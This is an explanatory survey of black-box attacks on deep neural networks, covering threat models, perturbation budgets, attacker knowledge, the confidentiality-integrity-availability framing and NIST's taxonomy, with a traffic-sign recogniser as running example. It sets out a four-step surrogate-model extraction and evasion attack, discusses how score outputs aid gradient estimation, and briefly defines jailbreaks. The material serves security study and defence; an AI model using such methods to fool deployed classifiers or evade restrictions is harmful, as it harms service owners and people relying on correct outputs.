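# Black-box attacks on deep neural networks: threat models for integrity and availability

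## What a threat model for a neural network specifies

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network gives mostly right answers on a collection of examples. These networks recognise objects in photographs, filter spam and flag malicious software, and someone may profit from a wrong answer in each of these jobs. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. It is older than deep learning. Researchers showed in 2004 that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter, as Biggio and Roli recount in *Wild Patterns* (2017). Attacks on deep networks drew wide attention from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues found that image classifiers fail on pictures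 with changes that a person can hardly see.

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security), say that the security of any system is measured against its threat model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) nor its weights. The attacker usually accesses the network through an online service, sends it inputs, and uses the answers to choose what to send next. The outcome depends on how many inputs the service accepts, how much each answer reveals, how far the attacker may alter an image, and what data the attacker had at the start, all of which the threat model specifies.

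For example, a company might host a traffic-sign recogniser that it trained on 40,000 labelled images in 43 classes. A customer uploads a 32-by-32-pixel image and receives the five most likely labels, each with a score. Each customer can make up to 1,000 queries a day. The attacker is a customer who has also obtained 800 of the training images, or about 19 per class if they are evenly spread. The attacker may want to make the network read a stop sign as a speed limit, or to make the service unusable for everyone else.

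### Classifiers and adversarial examples

To the network, an image is a list of numbers x. With three colour channels, a 32 by 32 image has 3,072 of them, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The trained classifier is a function f that maps x to a vector of class scores, f₁(x) to f₄₃(x). Its label, C(x), is the class with the highest score. Write y for the true class and δ for the change that the attacker adds to the image. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, give the two standard definitions of a successful adversarial example:

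- untargeted: C(x + δ) ≠ y, so any wrong label will do;
- targeted: C(x + δ) = t, where t is a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

In both cases the size of the change, ‖δ‖ₚ, must not exceed the perturbation budget ε. The altered pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to remain a valid image.

Suppose the recogniser gives a photograph of a stop sign the scores 0.90 for "stop", 0.06 for "give way" and 0.02 for "speed limit". An untargeted attacker needs any wrong class to outscore "stop", and the closest is 0.84 below it. A targeted attacker who wants "speed limit" must close a gap of 0.88 and also outscore "give way". Biggio and Roli express each goal as a difference in scores that the attacker tries to maximise. For the untargeted attacker, this is the highest wrong score minus the true class's score. For the targeted attacker, it is the target class's score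 minus the highest score among the other classes. Either attack succeeds when its difference is positive.

An attacker with a fixed budget can keep widening the gap between the wrong label's score and the correct label's score after the label has flipped. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about such attacks is that an adversarial example should carry the smallest change that works. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change because they were studying how unstable networks are, but an attacker who wants a stop sign misread has no reason to use less than the full budget. Attackers still search for small changes when they see only labels, because they have no score to push up. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), for example, minimises the distance from the image to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes.

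A threat model must also define what counts as a wrong answer. The two conditions above compare the network's answer with the true class of the original image. Other definitions compare it with the network's own answer before the change, or with the true class of the image after the change. These definitions can give different results if the network had already misread the clean photograph, or if the attacker has repainted so much that the picture now really shows a speed limit. Suya and colleagues point out that the definitions give the same result in the usual experiment, where researchers start from correctly classified images and assume that a small change does not alter the true class.

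### What a perturbation budget permits

Most work on images uses one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Take an image with only four values. If the attacker moves each of them by 0.1, up or down, the L∞ size of the change is 0.1 and its L2 size is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. If the attacker moves one value by 0.2 and leaves the rest alone, both sizes are 0.2. An L∞ budget of 0.1 therefore allows the first change and forbids the second, while an L2 budget of 0.2 allows both. On the 3,072 values of a traffic-sign image the two norms drift much further apart:

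| Change to the image | L∞ size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| every value by 0.1 | 0.10 | 5.54 |
| two values by 1.0 each, the rest unchanged | 1.0 | 1.41 |

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a defence claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5. They argue that an attacker who beats it with an L∞ change of 0.1 has learnt something useful but has not disproved the claim. Spread over the whole image, such a change has an L2 size of 5.54, more than three times the bound (see table).

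Budgets also vary between datasets. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) cites common L∞ limits of 0.3 for handwritten digits, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8 for small colour photographs, on a scale from 0 to 255. When both are put on the same scale, the limit for digits is almost ten times the limit for photographs.

No norm captures what a person notices, and in some fields the size of the change doesn't matter. An attacker modifying malware, for example, can change any amount of code as long as the program still works. Carlini and colleagues call norm bounds a highly limited model of real threats, but defend their use because the bounds are exact and because a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

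### Goal, knowledge and capability

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and they link it to falsifiability. Suppose the company announces only that its recogniser is "robust". A critic can refute this by uploading a picture of a speed-limit sign in place of the stop sign, since the claim sets no limit on how the image may change. Or the company can answer every successful attack by saying that it never meant that kind, and then no experiment could count against the claim. The claim becomes testable when the company specifies which changes, how many queries and what prior knowledge it allows the attacker.

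Comparisons between attacks have the same problem. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compare four attacks on undefended classifiers of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One succeeded on 93.48 percent of images with a budget of 10/256 per value, and another on 19.14 percent with 8/256. A third could completely rewrite 1,024 pixels and succeeded on 79.65 percent, and the fourth, at 72.4 percent, came from a paper that did not specify its budget. Fenaux and Kerschbaum suspect that the best attack leads partly because its algorithm is better and partly because the budgets and norms differ, but the two effects cannot be separated using these figures alone. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning systems that act in the world, states the general rule that success rates are not comparable across threat models or objectives (*Physical AI*, 2026).

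The raw rate is also flawed because it counts images that the network would have misclassified anyway. The classifiers facing the strongest of the four attacks misclassified about 25 percent of unaltered photographs. Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose squaring the raw rate and subtracting the square of the error rate on unaltered images. That attack then scores 0.935² − 0.251² ≈ 0.81, and an attack that left the error rate unchanged would score 0.

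The attack paper *GuidedRay* (2026) gives a full specification of its threat model. The attacker sees only the top label for each query. Given a correctly classified starting image, a target class t, a threshold ε and a query limit Q, the attack succeeds only if it finds an image within ε of the start that the network labels t, using at most Q queries. The attacker also begins with at least one reference image that the network already assigns to t, which need not resemble the starting image or come from the training data.

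The stop-sign attack takes the same form. The goal is C(x + δ) = "speed limit", and 8/255 in the L∞ norm is a reasonable budget. The query budget is 1,000 if the attacker must finish within a day, or 30,000 if a month is acceptable. The 800 images probably include speed-limit signs, which can serve as reference images. Making the service unusable must be specified differently because it is an availability violation (legitimate users lose timely or usable service), while the misread sign is an integrity violation (the system gives wrong outputs that serve the attacker). Success then means delay or lost service, and ε has no role because the uploaded image doesn't need to look like a stop sign.

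Two more assumptions often go unstated. The first is that the attacker can edit the pixels directly, as a customer who uploads image files can. Someone who wants to fool a passing car's camera has to alter the sign itself, for instance with stickers, and the alteration must work at different distances, at different angles and in different light. The second assumption is that someone would want to achieve the stated goal. Attacks on stop signs are a standard example, but Carlini and colleagues remark that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

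### How much the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the weights. A white-box attacker knows all four exactly. A grey-box attacker knows some of them, typically the features and the kind of algorithm, and approximates the others, for instance by training a similar network on similar data. A black-box attacker has to approximate all four but still knows something about them. For example, anyone who uses a traffic-sign recogniser knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training images showed traffic signs.

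The boundaries between these categories are unsettled, and the 800 stolen images fall on one of them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists access to data distributed like the training set among its grey-box assumptions. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) also classes access to a subset of the training data as grey-box, while *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) defines a black-box attacker as having no training data. Papernot and colleagues at one point call an attacker with even part of the training data white-box, although their own table of attacks includes black-box attackers who have such data. Suya and colleagues keep these attackers in the black-box category and grade them by how much data they hold and how closely it matches the target's. Their usage suits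 a hosted service best, because the network is the well-kept secret there. The customer with 800 images is then a black-box attacker with auxiliary data, meaning data held before the first query.

Some attackers cannot query the target model at all. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who writes malware to evade a victim's detector but cannot test it on that detector first. Several papers call this setting "no-box", which *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defines as no knowledge and no direct access. But an attacker can lack one without lacking the other. The ImageNet attack that succeeded on 93.48 percent of images used no queries to its targets, but its attacker had the targets' training data and training procedure.

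The no-query attacker does lose the chance to adapt. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes this in terms of game theory. An attacker who has the weights or can send queries moves second, after learning something about what the defender has done. An attacker with neither in effect moves at the same time as the defender and must commit to an input without knowing how the target will respond.

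Carlini and colleagues advise designers of a defence to assume that the attacker knows all its workings, because robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), any convincing threat model should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. This is sound advice for showing that a defence works. Testing against weaker attackers is still useful, because a white-box test gives only the worst case and doesn't show the sign-recognition company what a customer with 1,000 queries a day can achieve.

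### Changing inputs and changing training data

All the attacks described so far are evasion attacks, which change the network's input at prediction time and leave the network itself unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the network learns the wrong thing. NIST lists control of training data, control of the data at prediction time and query access as separate capabilities, and an attacker may have any of them without the others. A backdoor attack usually needs the first two, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later gives the trained network an input that contains the same pattern.

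Papernot and colleagues distinguish read access to training data, which lets an attacker imitate a model, from write access, which lets an attacker corrupt it. The customer with 800 images has only copies, so relabelling every stop sign among them as a speed limit would not change any weights in the company's network.

Write access to the same 800 images would let an adversary alter the data the network learns from. Papernot and colleagues cite a theorem by Kearns and a co-author showing that if an adversary controls a fraction β of the training examples, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of e or lower unless β ≤ e/(1 + e). For β = 0.02, the lowest error rate that any algorithm could guarantee is about 2 percent. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not predict how 800 altered signs would affect this particular network, but read access alone implies no comparable limit.

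Evasion and poisoning are harder to tell apart when a system keeps learning from its users. If the company retrained each week on customers' uploads, a single customer could add 7,000 images a week to the original 40,000, and every query would also be a training example. The taxonomy by Suya and colleagues does not cover systems that keep learning. The sign recogniser's weights also stay fixed during the attack.

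## How confidentiality, integrity and availability sort attacks

Computer security traditionally sorts attackers' aims by which of three properties of a system they threaten: confidentiality, integrity or availability, known as the CIA triad. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) gives general definitions. Confidentiality is the protection of data against unauthorised access. Integrity is the guarantee that data are complete and correct and have not been tampered with. Availability is the guarantee that people can always use a service or its data as intended. For example, an attacker who reads a bank's customer records breaches confidentiality, one who changes a balance breaches integrity, and one who takes the bank's website offline breaches availability.

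The terms fit neural networks less well. Suppose a customer of the traffic-sign service uploads an image of an altered stop sign and gets back "speed limit". The answer is wrong even though the image arrived as the customer sent it, the weights are unchanged since training, and the program ran as designed. Researchers still call this an integrity violation because they have extended the word from stored data to the correctness of a network's outputs. Berghoff and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "integrity" and "availability" have slightly different meanings in this field than usual, and add that researchers have widely adopted this usage.

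### Letting intruders in and shutting users out

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, applied two of the three properties to machine learning eight years before adversarial examples for deep networks drew wide attention. Their running example is an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and labels each event "normal" or "intrusion". They describe an attack on such a system by its position on three axes:

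- Influence: a causative attack tampers with the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and gathers information about the system, for instance by probing it.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a small set of inputs, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class, such as any intrusion that gets through.
- Security violation: the attack violates either integrity or availability.

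Later authors call causative attacks poisoning, and evasion attacks are exploratory. On this axis, "targeted" refers to the input, whereas in the literature on adversarial examples it usually refers to the wrong label. An attacker who wants one particular stop sign misread as anything else is targeted in the sense of Barreno and colleagues but untargeted in the later sense.

The third axis separates integrity attacks from availability attacks. An integrity attack gets intrusions labelled as normal (false negatives), and a single missed intrusion is enough for it to succeed. An availability attack causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable, and the administrator may have to switch the detector off.

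Confidentiality does not appear on this axis. Barreno and colleagues treat information about the system as something an attacker gathers to reach another goal. They note that even a reply such as "Request denied" helps an attacker work out which inputs the system accepts.

Four years later the same group changed the definitions. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines the integrity goal as keeping attackers from reaching a system's assets, and the availability goal as keeping them from interfering with normal operation. Integrity attacks still work through false negatives, but availability attacks now cause denial of service, "usually via false positives". For example, a dishonest merchant might want a detector to block a competitor's customers as intruders. The main test for an availability attack is now the kind of error rather than the number of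 errors, which was the test in 2006, so training a filter to block one particular message counts as an availability attack.

The group's spam examples show that attacks on integrity and availability can both work by sending messages that the filter will train on. To violate integrity, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words occur cannot tell these apart, so once it has learnt to accept the harmless message, it lets the advertisement through. To violate availability, the attacker sends obvious spam padded with words from ordinary mail. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block the recipient's real messages.

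Barreno and colleagues express the difference as a cost function that assigns a cost to each combination of input, true label and predicted label. Suppose a filter receives 600 legitimate messages and 400 spam messages, and the cost is 1 for each spam message the user reads and 20 for each legitimate message lost. An integrity attack that lets 40 spam messages through has a total cost of 40, while an availability attack that blocks 40 legitimate messages has a total cost of 800. Both attacks raise the error rate by 4 percentage points, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

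Barreno and colleagues restrict this scheme to two classes because errors are harder to sort when there are more. A sign recogniser with 43 classes has no obvious "positive" answer, so reading a stop sign as a speed limit is neither a false positive nor a false negative. Even with two classes, the effect of a false positive depends on what a positive answer triggers. In intrusion detection it shuts out a legitimate user, but in face recognition it can let an impostor in, which is why Papernot and colleagues list false positives there as a threat to integrity.

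Some of the group's examples of denial of service involve no misclassification. In one, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a large campaign, and the victim's inbox fills with bounced messages, holiday replies and complaints. The filter correctly classifies these as not spam, but the victim can no longer find important mail. In another, an attacker sends many emails with images, which take a filter much longer to analyse than text, so other messages arrive late or not at all. Barreno and colleagues found that exploratory availability attacks on the learning component of a system were "not common" in 2010. They suspected that an attacker without control over training had easier ways to deny service.

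### Adding confidentiality, privacy and the wider system

Papernot and colleagues (2016) use the whole triad and add privacy as a fourth property. Attacks on confidentiality expose the training data or the model's structure or parameters, which may be valuable intellectual property. Attacks on integrity induce outputs or behaviour that the attacker chooses. Attacks on availability reduce the quality of the outputs (such as their confidence or consistency), the speed of the system, or access to it.

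Papernot and colleagues explain in the 2018 version of their survey that the line between confidentiality and privacy depends on who distrusts whom. A model owner who distrusts the model's users wants its parameters to stay confidential. Patients who distrust a hospital's software supplier want their records kept confidential from the supplier, and they may also want to keep other users from inferring things about them from the model's answers. The methods overlap in all these cases.

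Papernot and colleagues also claim that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation". A trained classifier is a function that has a value for every valid image, so only the service around it can become unavailable. For example, the server may be overloaded, the camera may be covered, or the answer may come after the car has passed the sign. To say that a recogniser is unavailable, one has to specify who needs its answers, how they get them and by when.

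The model does affect how long an answer takes, because some networks do more arithmetic on some inputs than on others. An attacker can exploit this with a sponge example, an input made to increase the time or energy the model uses. Whether the delay matters still depends on the system. An extra tenth of a second is acceptable in a photo archive but may be too long in a braking system.

Papernot and colleagues do not keep to the claim strictly. In the 2018 version, they write that the integrity and availability of a driverless car's vision model are necessary, but not sufficient, for other vehicles to use the road. Their table of attacks at prediction time has columns for integrity and privacy but none for availability, which suggests that little of the research they surveyed had addressed availability.

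Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, criticise the 2018 survey for covering only algorithms and training data, a scope they call outdated. This is a little harsh, since Papernot and colleagues did describe the path from sensor to action. But the wider literature does concentrate on data and models. Of the 52 papers on security threats in Chen and Babar's review, 15 concern attacks on data, 30 attacks on models and only 7 attacks on the rest of the system. If availability only makes sense for a whole system, this focus will tend to leave it understudied.

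### The NIST terms

The 2025 NIST taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is an attempt to standardise this vocabulary. For predictive systems, such as classifiers, it has three attacker objectives:

- An availability breakdown is a deliberate interference that disrupts the ability of other users or processes to get "timely and reliable access" to the system's services.
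- An integrity violation is a deliberate interference that forces the system to perform badly against its intended objectives and to produce predictions that serve the adversary's objective.
- A privacy compromise is the unintended leakage of restricted or proprietary information, including details of the training data, weights or architecture.

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that "confidentiality" is the more common term in traditional cybersecurity, but they chose "privacy" because researchers in adversarial machine learning tend to use it for leaks about both models and people. So Papernot and colleagues class copying the sign recogniser's weights as a breach of confidentiality, while NIST classes it as a privacy compromise, even though the training images show only road signs.

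For generative systems, which produce text, images or other content, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth objective, misuse enablement, in which the attacker tries to get round the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use. The standard example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The service stays up, no secret has to leak, and the user gets the output they asked for, but the harm may fall on a third party. One could argue that this is already an integrity violation, since the chatbot serves the attacker's objectives instead of its intended ones. But a separate category makes it clear that the attacker has broken the owner's restrictions. Misuse enablement has no counterpart for the sign recogniser, which can only return one of 43 labels.

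NIST's diagram of attacks on predictive systems shows the three objectives as separate circles, but several techniques appear in more than one circle. Model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters, can be used to attack either availability or integrity. So can clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples but cannot choose their labels. The taxonomy's index also lists supply-chain attacks beside the objectives, although a supply chain is a route into a system and not a kind of harm.

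The taxonomy also pairs each objective with the capabilities it requires. It lists four kinds of attack on the availability of predictive systems. Three are forms of poisoning and require influence over the training data or the model. The fourth, the energy-latency attack, uses inputs such as sponge examples and requires only query access. Black-box evasion, which violates integrity, also requires only query access. A customer who can only upload images therefore has one listed way to violate availability and one to violate integrity.

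### Four hard cases

A single misread stop sign is the easiest case to classify, because every other customer still gets normal service. NIST would call it an integrity violation, as would Papernot and colleagues. Barreno and colleagues would first have to choose which signs count as dangerous, but a missed stop sign is similar enough to a missed intrusion to count as an integrity violation for them too. The recogniser also misreads some signs without any attacker, but NIST's definition excludes those mistakes because it requires deliberate interference.

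Suppose an attacker makes a recogniser report a stop sign in every image, so that every car using it brakes. This is an integrity violation by any of the later definitions, because the network is producing wrong outputs of the attacker's choosing. But the drivers also can't use their cars, and the traffic behind them is blocked. Papernot and colleagues give nearly this example under denial of service. In the 2016 version of their survey, the forced stop halts traffic on the highway, while in the 2018 version it prevents the owner from using the car. The NIST definition refers to access to the system's own services, so before classifying the attack, an analyst has to decide whether "the system" means the recogniser, which still responds promptly, or the car, which no longer drives.

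False alarms can cause harm through their volume. Imagine a detector that checks a million connections a day, ten of which are real intrusions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, staff receive about 100 false alarms a day and can look into each one. If an attacker raises the rate to 1 percent, they receive about 10,000. The detector still catches all ten intrusions and its accuracy is still about 99 percent, but only one alarm in a thousand is real. This is an availability attack under both of the definitions by Barreno and colleagues. If staff respond by switching the detector off, it may become an integrity attack, because the next intruder will get in unopposed.

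Correct answers can also arrive too late. This is the only one of the four cases in which service fails while every output is right. If an attacker delays the recogniser's answer by two seconds, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in that time and may already be past the stop sign when the correct label arrives. The 2006 definition by Barreno and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it counts classification errors. Their 2010 wording leaves room for it, since it treats false positives as the usual route to denial of service, not the only one. Papernot and colleagues cover it by including speed, and NIST by requiring timely access.

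### Is loss of availability just integrity failure at scale?

Many availability violations, including the braking cars and the false alarms, are arguably just integrity violations in large numbers. Berghoff and colleagues write in a footnote that the prevalent attacks on availability result from large-scale violation of the integrity of a system's outputs. For example, a sign recogniser that chose among its 43 labels at random would answer every request at once, but it would be right only about 2 percent of the time, so no customer could use it. The service becomes unusable somewhere between one wrong answer and that extreme, but none of the definitions gives a numerical threshold, and the 2006 definition refers only to "so many" errors.

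Papernot and colleagues accept that attacks on integrity and availability are closely related in goal and method, and their survey lists confidence reduction under both. If a detector raises an alarm only when its confidence exceeds 0.90, an attacker who lowers the score of their own intrusion from 0.95 to 0.85 gets past it, which violates integrity. The same drop can violate availability. If an app shows drivers a sign only when its confidence exceeds 0.90, an attacker who lowers the scores of signs that other people photograph leaves those people with a blank screen.

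This objection can be answered because the triad classifies harms, and a single technique can cause several of them. Definitions of availability have moved towards this view. Papernot and colleagues described availability attacks in 2016 as preventing access to meaningful outputs, and in 2018 they specified that "legitimate users" lost this access. NIST likewise refers to "other users or processes". On this reading, the number of wrong answers matters less than who receives them.

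The distinction matters for the traffic-sign service because an attacker can cause many integrity violations without reducing the number of useful answers other customers get. Suppose those customers send 10,000 images a day and get a correct answer within half a second for 9,500 of them. An attacker uses all 1,000 of their own daily queries on altered images and gets a wrong label every time. The other customers still get 9,500 useful answers, because the weights are fixed and one customer's images do not affect another's results. If the attacker could poison the training data and halve the recogniser's accuracy, the other customers would get 4,750. If the attacker left the accuracy alone but delayed 60 percent of answers past the half-second limit, the other customers would get 3,800.

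Errors cause a loss of availability only when they affect other people's requests. If a hosted classifier does not learn from its users, a black-box attacker usually cannot cause such errors through queries alone. Slowing the service is then the more direct way to reduce availability, which is consistent with NIST's pairing of query access with energy-latency attacks. An attacker can also affect many users by altering an object they all encounter. A single sign with stickers could mislead every car that passes, and the attacker would need no access to the cars' software.

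Counting useful answers to legitimate users also has a drawback, since it combines wrong answers with late ones. A company that sees its useful answers fall from 9,500 to 4,000 still has to find out whether the others were wrong or late. Wrong answers may call for retraining, while late ones may call for more servers or a limit on requests that need a lot of computation. The objectors are right that the technique matters to whoever has to repair the system, and the triad does not identify it.

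Attacks are also hard to classify because NIST sorts them by the attacker's objective, while a company usually sees only the effects. An engineer who finds that the recogniser has started misreading hundreds of stop signs may not know whether the attacker wanted one of those errors or wanted to ruin the product. Barreno and colleagues could classify their examples confidently because they invented the attackers and so knew their goals.

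The overview *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) deliberately omits the triad, the "classic" sorting of goals, and instead emphasises that security and privacy must agree with the ordinary goals of machine learning, such as doing well on new data. This avoids the dispute over where the boundaries between categories lie, but a security team still needs to say which loss it is trying to prevent. The triad works well enough for that if one event may fall under two headings.

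### From a leak to a wrong answer

One attack can also violate the properties one after another. Model extraction uses queries to copy a model's behaviour or recover its parameters, and Vassilev and colleagues say it is often a step towards another attack. An attacker who learns the weights and architecture can switch to white-box methods. Preventing extraction may therefore also prevent some integrity violations.

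The customer with 800 training images could proceed as follows:

1. The customer uploads all 800 images, which fits within one day's query limit, and records the labels and scores that come back for each.
2. The customer trains a surrogate model (a local model that stands in for the target) to give similar scores. To the extent that it succeeds, this breaches the confidentiality of the company's model.
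3. Working on the surrogate, whose weights are known, the customer computes a small change that makes a stop sign look like a speed limit to it. This needs no queries.
4. The customer uploads the altered stop sign. If the company's recogniser also returns "speed limit", integrity has failed.

Most of the 800 answers in step 1 will be correct, and the images are ordinary photographs of signs, so a company that watches only for wrong outputs would see nothing unusual until step 4. The last step may fail, because a change that fools the surrogate may not fool the target. Papernot and colleagues also describe using the surrogate to test inputs before submitting them to the target, and they class this as reconnaissance.

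Some surrogates involve no leak from the target. If the customer trained one on the 800 labelled images without querying the target, the target's confidentiality would be intact. The company would still have lost confidential data if the images came from its own files.

Conversely, corrupting training data can help an attacker breach confidentiality. In property inference, an attacker tries to learn a general fact about the training data, such as the share of records from a certain group. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that poisoning the data first can make this inference more effective.

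An experiment or security review needs a separate measure for each harm. For example, a success rate on altered images does not measure how long other users wait.

| Harm | Asset | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality: the model leaks | Weights, architecture and behaviour | A customer copies the sign recogniser through queries | Agreement between copy and original on new images, for a given number of queries |
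| Confidentiality or privacy: the data leak | Training records and facts about the people in them | An outsider learns that a patient's record was in a medical training set | Share of true members identified, at a low rate of false accusations |
| Integrity: outputs serve the attacker | Correctness of answers | The recogniser reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit | Success rate within the perturbation and query budgets, set against errors on unaltered images |
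| Availability: legitimate users lose service | Timely and usable answers | Other customers' results arrive too late to use | Share of legitimate requests answered correctly before a deadline, with wrong and late answers counted separately |
| Misuse: users get round restrictions (generative systems) | The owner's limits on use | A jailbroken chatbot answers a forbidden request | Share of forbidden requests that the system fulfils |

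## What the attacker can ask, see and already hold

The customer could try to copy the sign recogniser because the service returns scores and the customer's images came from the recogniser's training set. Other black-box attackers have different access and data. Suya and colleagues classify them along four dimensions: whether the attacker can query the target, how much each answer reveals, how closely the attacker's data match the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. They treat the availability of pretrained models published by others as a subdivision of these four.

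### Queries before the attack

The first dimension is interactive access, meaning the queries an attacker can make before submitting the final adversarial example. A customer of the sign service has this access, but the malware writer who can't test a program on the victim's detector does not.

Attackers with interactive access vary widely in how many queries they can make. A hosted service can limit queries or charge for them. But a company may instead ship a model to the customer's own computer inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that keeps the weights encrypted. The attacker still can't read the weights but can query the model as fast as the hardware allows. Ten queries a second is 864,000 a day, compared with 1,000 for the hosted sign recogniser. Suya and colleagues put both attackers in the same category, so a threat model still has to include the query budget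 separately.

Attackers may also pool their queries. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* that an attacker looking for an adversarial example usually discards most of the answers it collects. Another attacker who wants to copy the same model could buy those answers or share the cost of the queries. If each customer is limited to 1,000 queries a day, a group of ten can make 10,000.

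### What each answer reveals

A service can answer a query with a label, with the top few scores, or with all of them. For the photograph of a stop sign, the answers might look like this:

| Response | What the attacker sees | What a small change to the image can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | "stop" | Nothing until the label flips |
| Top-k scores, with k = 5 | "stop" 0.90, "give way" 0.06, "speed limit" 0.02 and two more | Any rise or fall among the listed classes |
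| All scores | 43 numbers | Any rise or fall in any class |

An attacker who sees scores can measure the effect of a change too small to flip the label. If brightening one corner raises the score for "speed limit" from 0.020 to 0.023, the attacker learns that the change helps and by how much. Many such measurements give an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. An attacker who sees only labels gets "stop" for both images. One label out of 43 carries at most log₂ 43 ≈ 5.4 bits of information, and almost none when the attacker could have predicted it. Label-only attackers therefore tend to work near the decision boundary, where small changes can flip the label.

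Top-k scores are as useful to an attacker as the full set only while the class of interest stays on the list. Suppose a model with 43 classes returns only its top five scores, which add up to 0.995, and "speed limit" falls to sixth place. Since all 43 scores add up to 1, the attacker knows only that "speed limit" scores at most 0.005 and can't see whether a change to the input has raised it. An untargeted attacker avoids this problem because the true class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. Suya and colleagues note that most attacks designed for full scores therefore run directly on top-k scores if any wrong label will do.

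The phrase "top-k" can also describe the attacker's goal. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack meant to change all of the top K predictions, which for the sign recogniser could mean removing "stop" from the whole list of five. This is harder than changing only the top prediction, but the attacker sees the probability of every class, not just the few scores that a more restrictive service would return.

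Commercial services return several kinds of partial list. Google Cloud's image-labelling service returns ten labels by default, each with a score between 0 and 1. Amazon's Rekognition omits labels below a confidence threshold, which defaults to 55 percent for general labels, and returns at most 1,000 labels. According to AWS's *ModerationLabel*, the default threshold for flagging unwanted content is 50 percent. A threshold differs from a fixed k because the number of labels varies and a label can disappear when its own score drops. An older Google developer reference describes a safe-search feature that fits none of the three kinds, because it returns a likelihood as text instead of a numerical score.

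The caller can often change these settings. AWS's *MediaAnalysisDetectModerationLabelsConfig* allows a threshold from 0 to 100 in moderation jobs, so an attacker who wants low scores can request them. A threat model should therefore record the most a service will return on request, not just its default output. It should also record whether the service alters the scores. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) keeps the top label but slightly changes the scores, so that an attacker who estimates a gradient from them gets a misleading direction.

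### How closely the attacker's data match

Suya and colleagues measure the quality of auxiliary data by comparing distributions, meaning the populations from which two sets of images come, rather than the particular files. They look for overlap in the images and in the labels, and overlap is complete when both match. With images of the same 43 kinds of sign, the attacker can train a surrogate with the same 43 outputs and compute locally how far "speed limit" scores below "stop".

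Partial overlap makes this harder. If the attacker has photographs of another country's signs, only some classes will match, and the attacker has to work out which of the surrogate's labels correspond to the target's. If there is no overlap, for instance because the attacker has only photographs of faces, the surrogate has no output for "stop" or "speed limit". It may still have learnt to detect edges and textures that the sign recogniser also uses, and the attacker can try to disturb those.

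A collection has partial overlap if it shares anywhere from one to 42 of the 43 classes. Which classes it shares may matter more than how many, since 42 classes are of limited use to the stop-sign attacker if the missing one is "speed limit".

### Three meanings of partial training data

An attacker who holds "part of the training data" could have any of three collections:

- 800 of the 40,000 images on which the company trained the network;
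- 800 new photographs of the same 43 kinds of sign, taken under the same conditions, none of which the network has seen;
- 800 photographs of another country's signs, which share some classes, shapes and colours with the training set.

Suya and colleagues classify the first two as complete overlap and only the third as partial. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the first a "partial training dataset" and the second a "shadow" dataset. Duddu and colleagues instead list overlap with the training set and similarity of distribution as separate factors, each of which can help an attack.

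For evasion, the first two collections probably lead to similar surrogates, because both show the same classes in roughly the same way. The difference between them matters more in attacks on confidentiality, such as membership inference, where the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. An attacker with real training records can upload them and study the target's outputs on known members. An attacker with a shadow dataset first has to train an imitation of the target and study its outputs on its own training images. When Liu, Li and colleagues attacked a classifier of small photographs, the method based on real records reached an accuracy of 0.631 and the method based on shadow data reached 0.664. Real training records therefore gave no advantage in that test, although the two attacks also differed in method.

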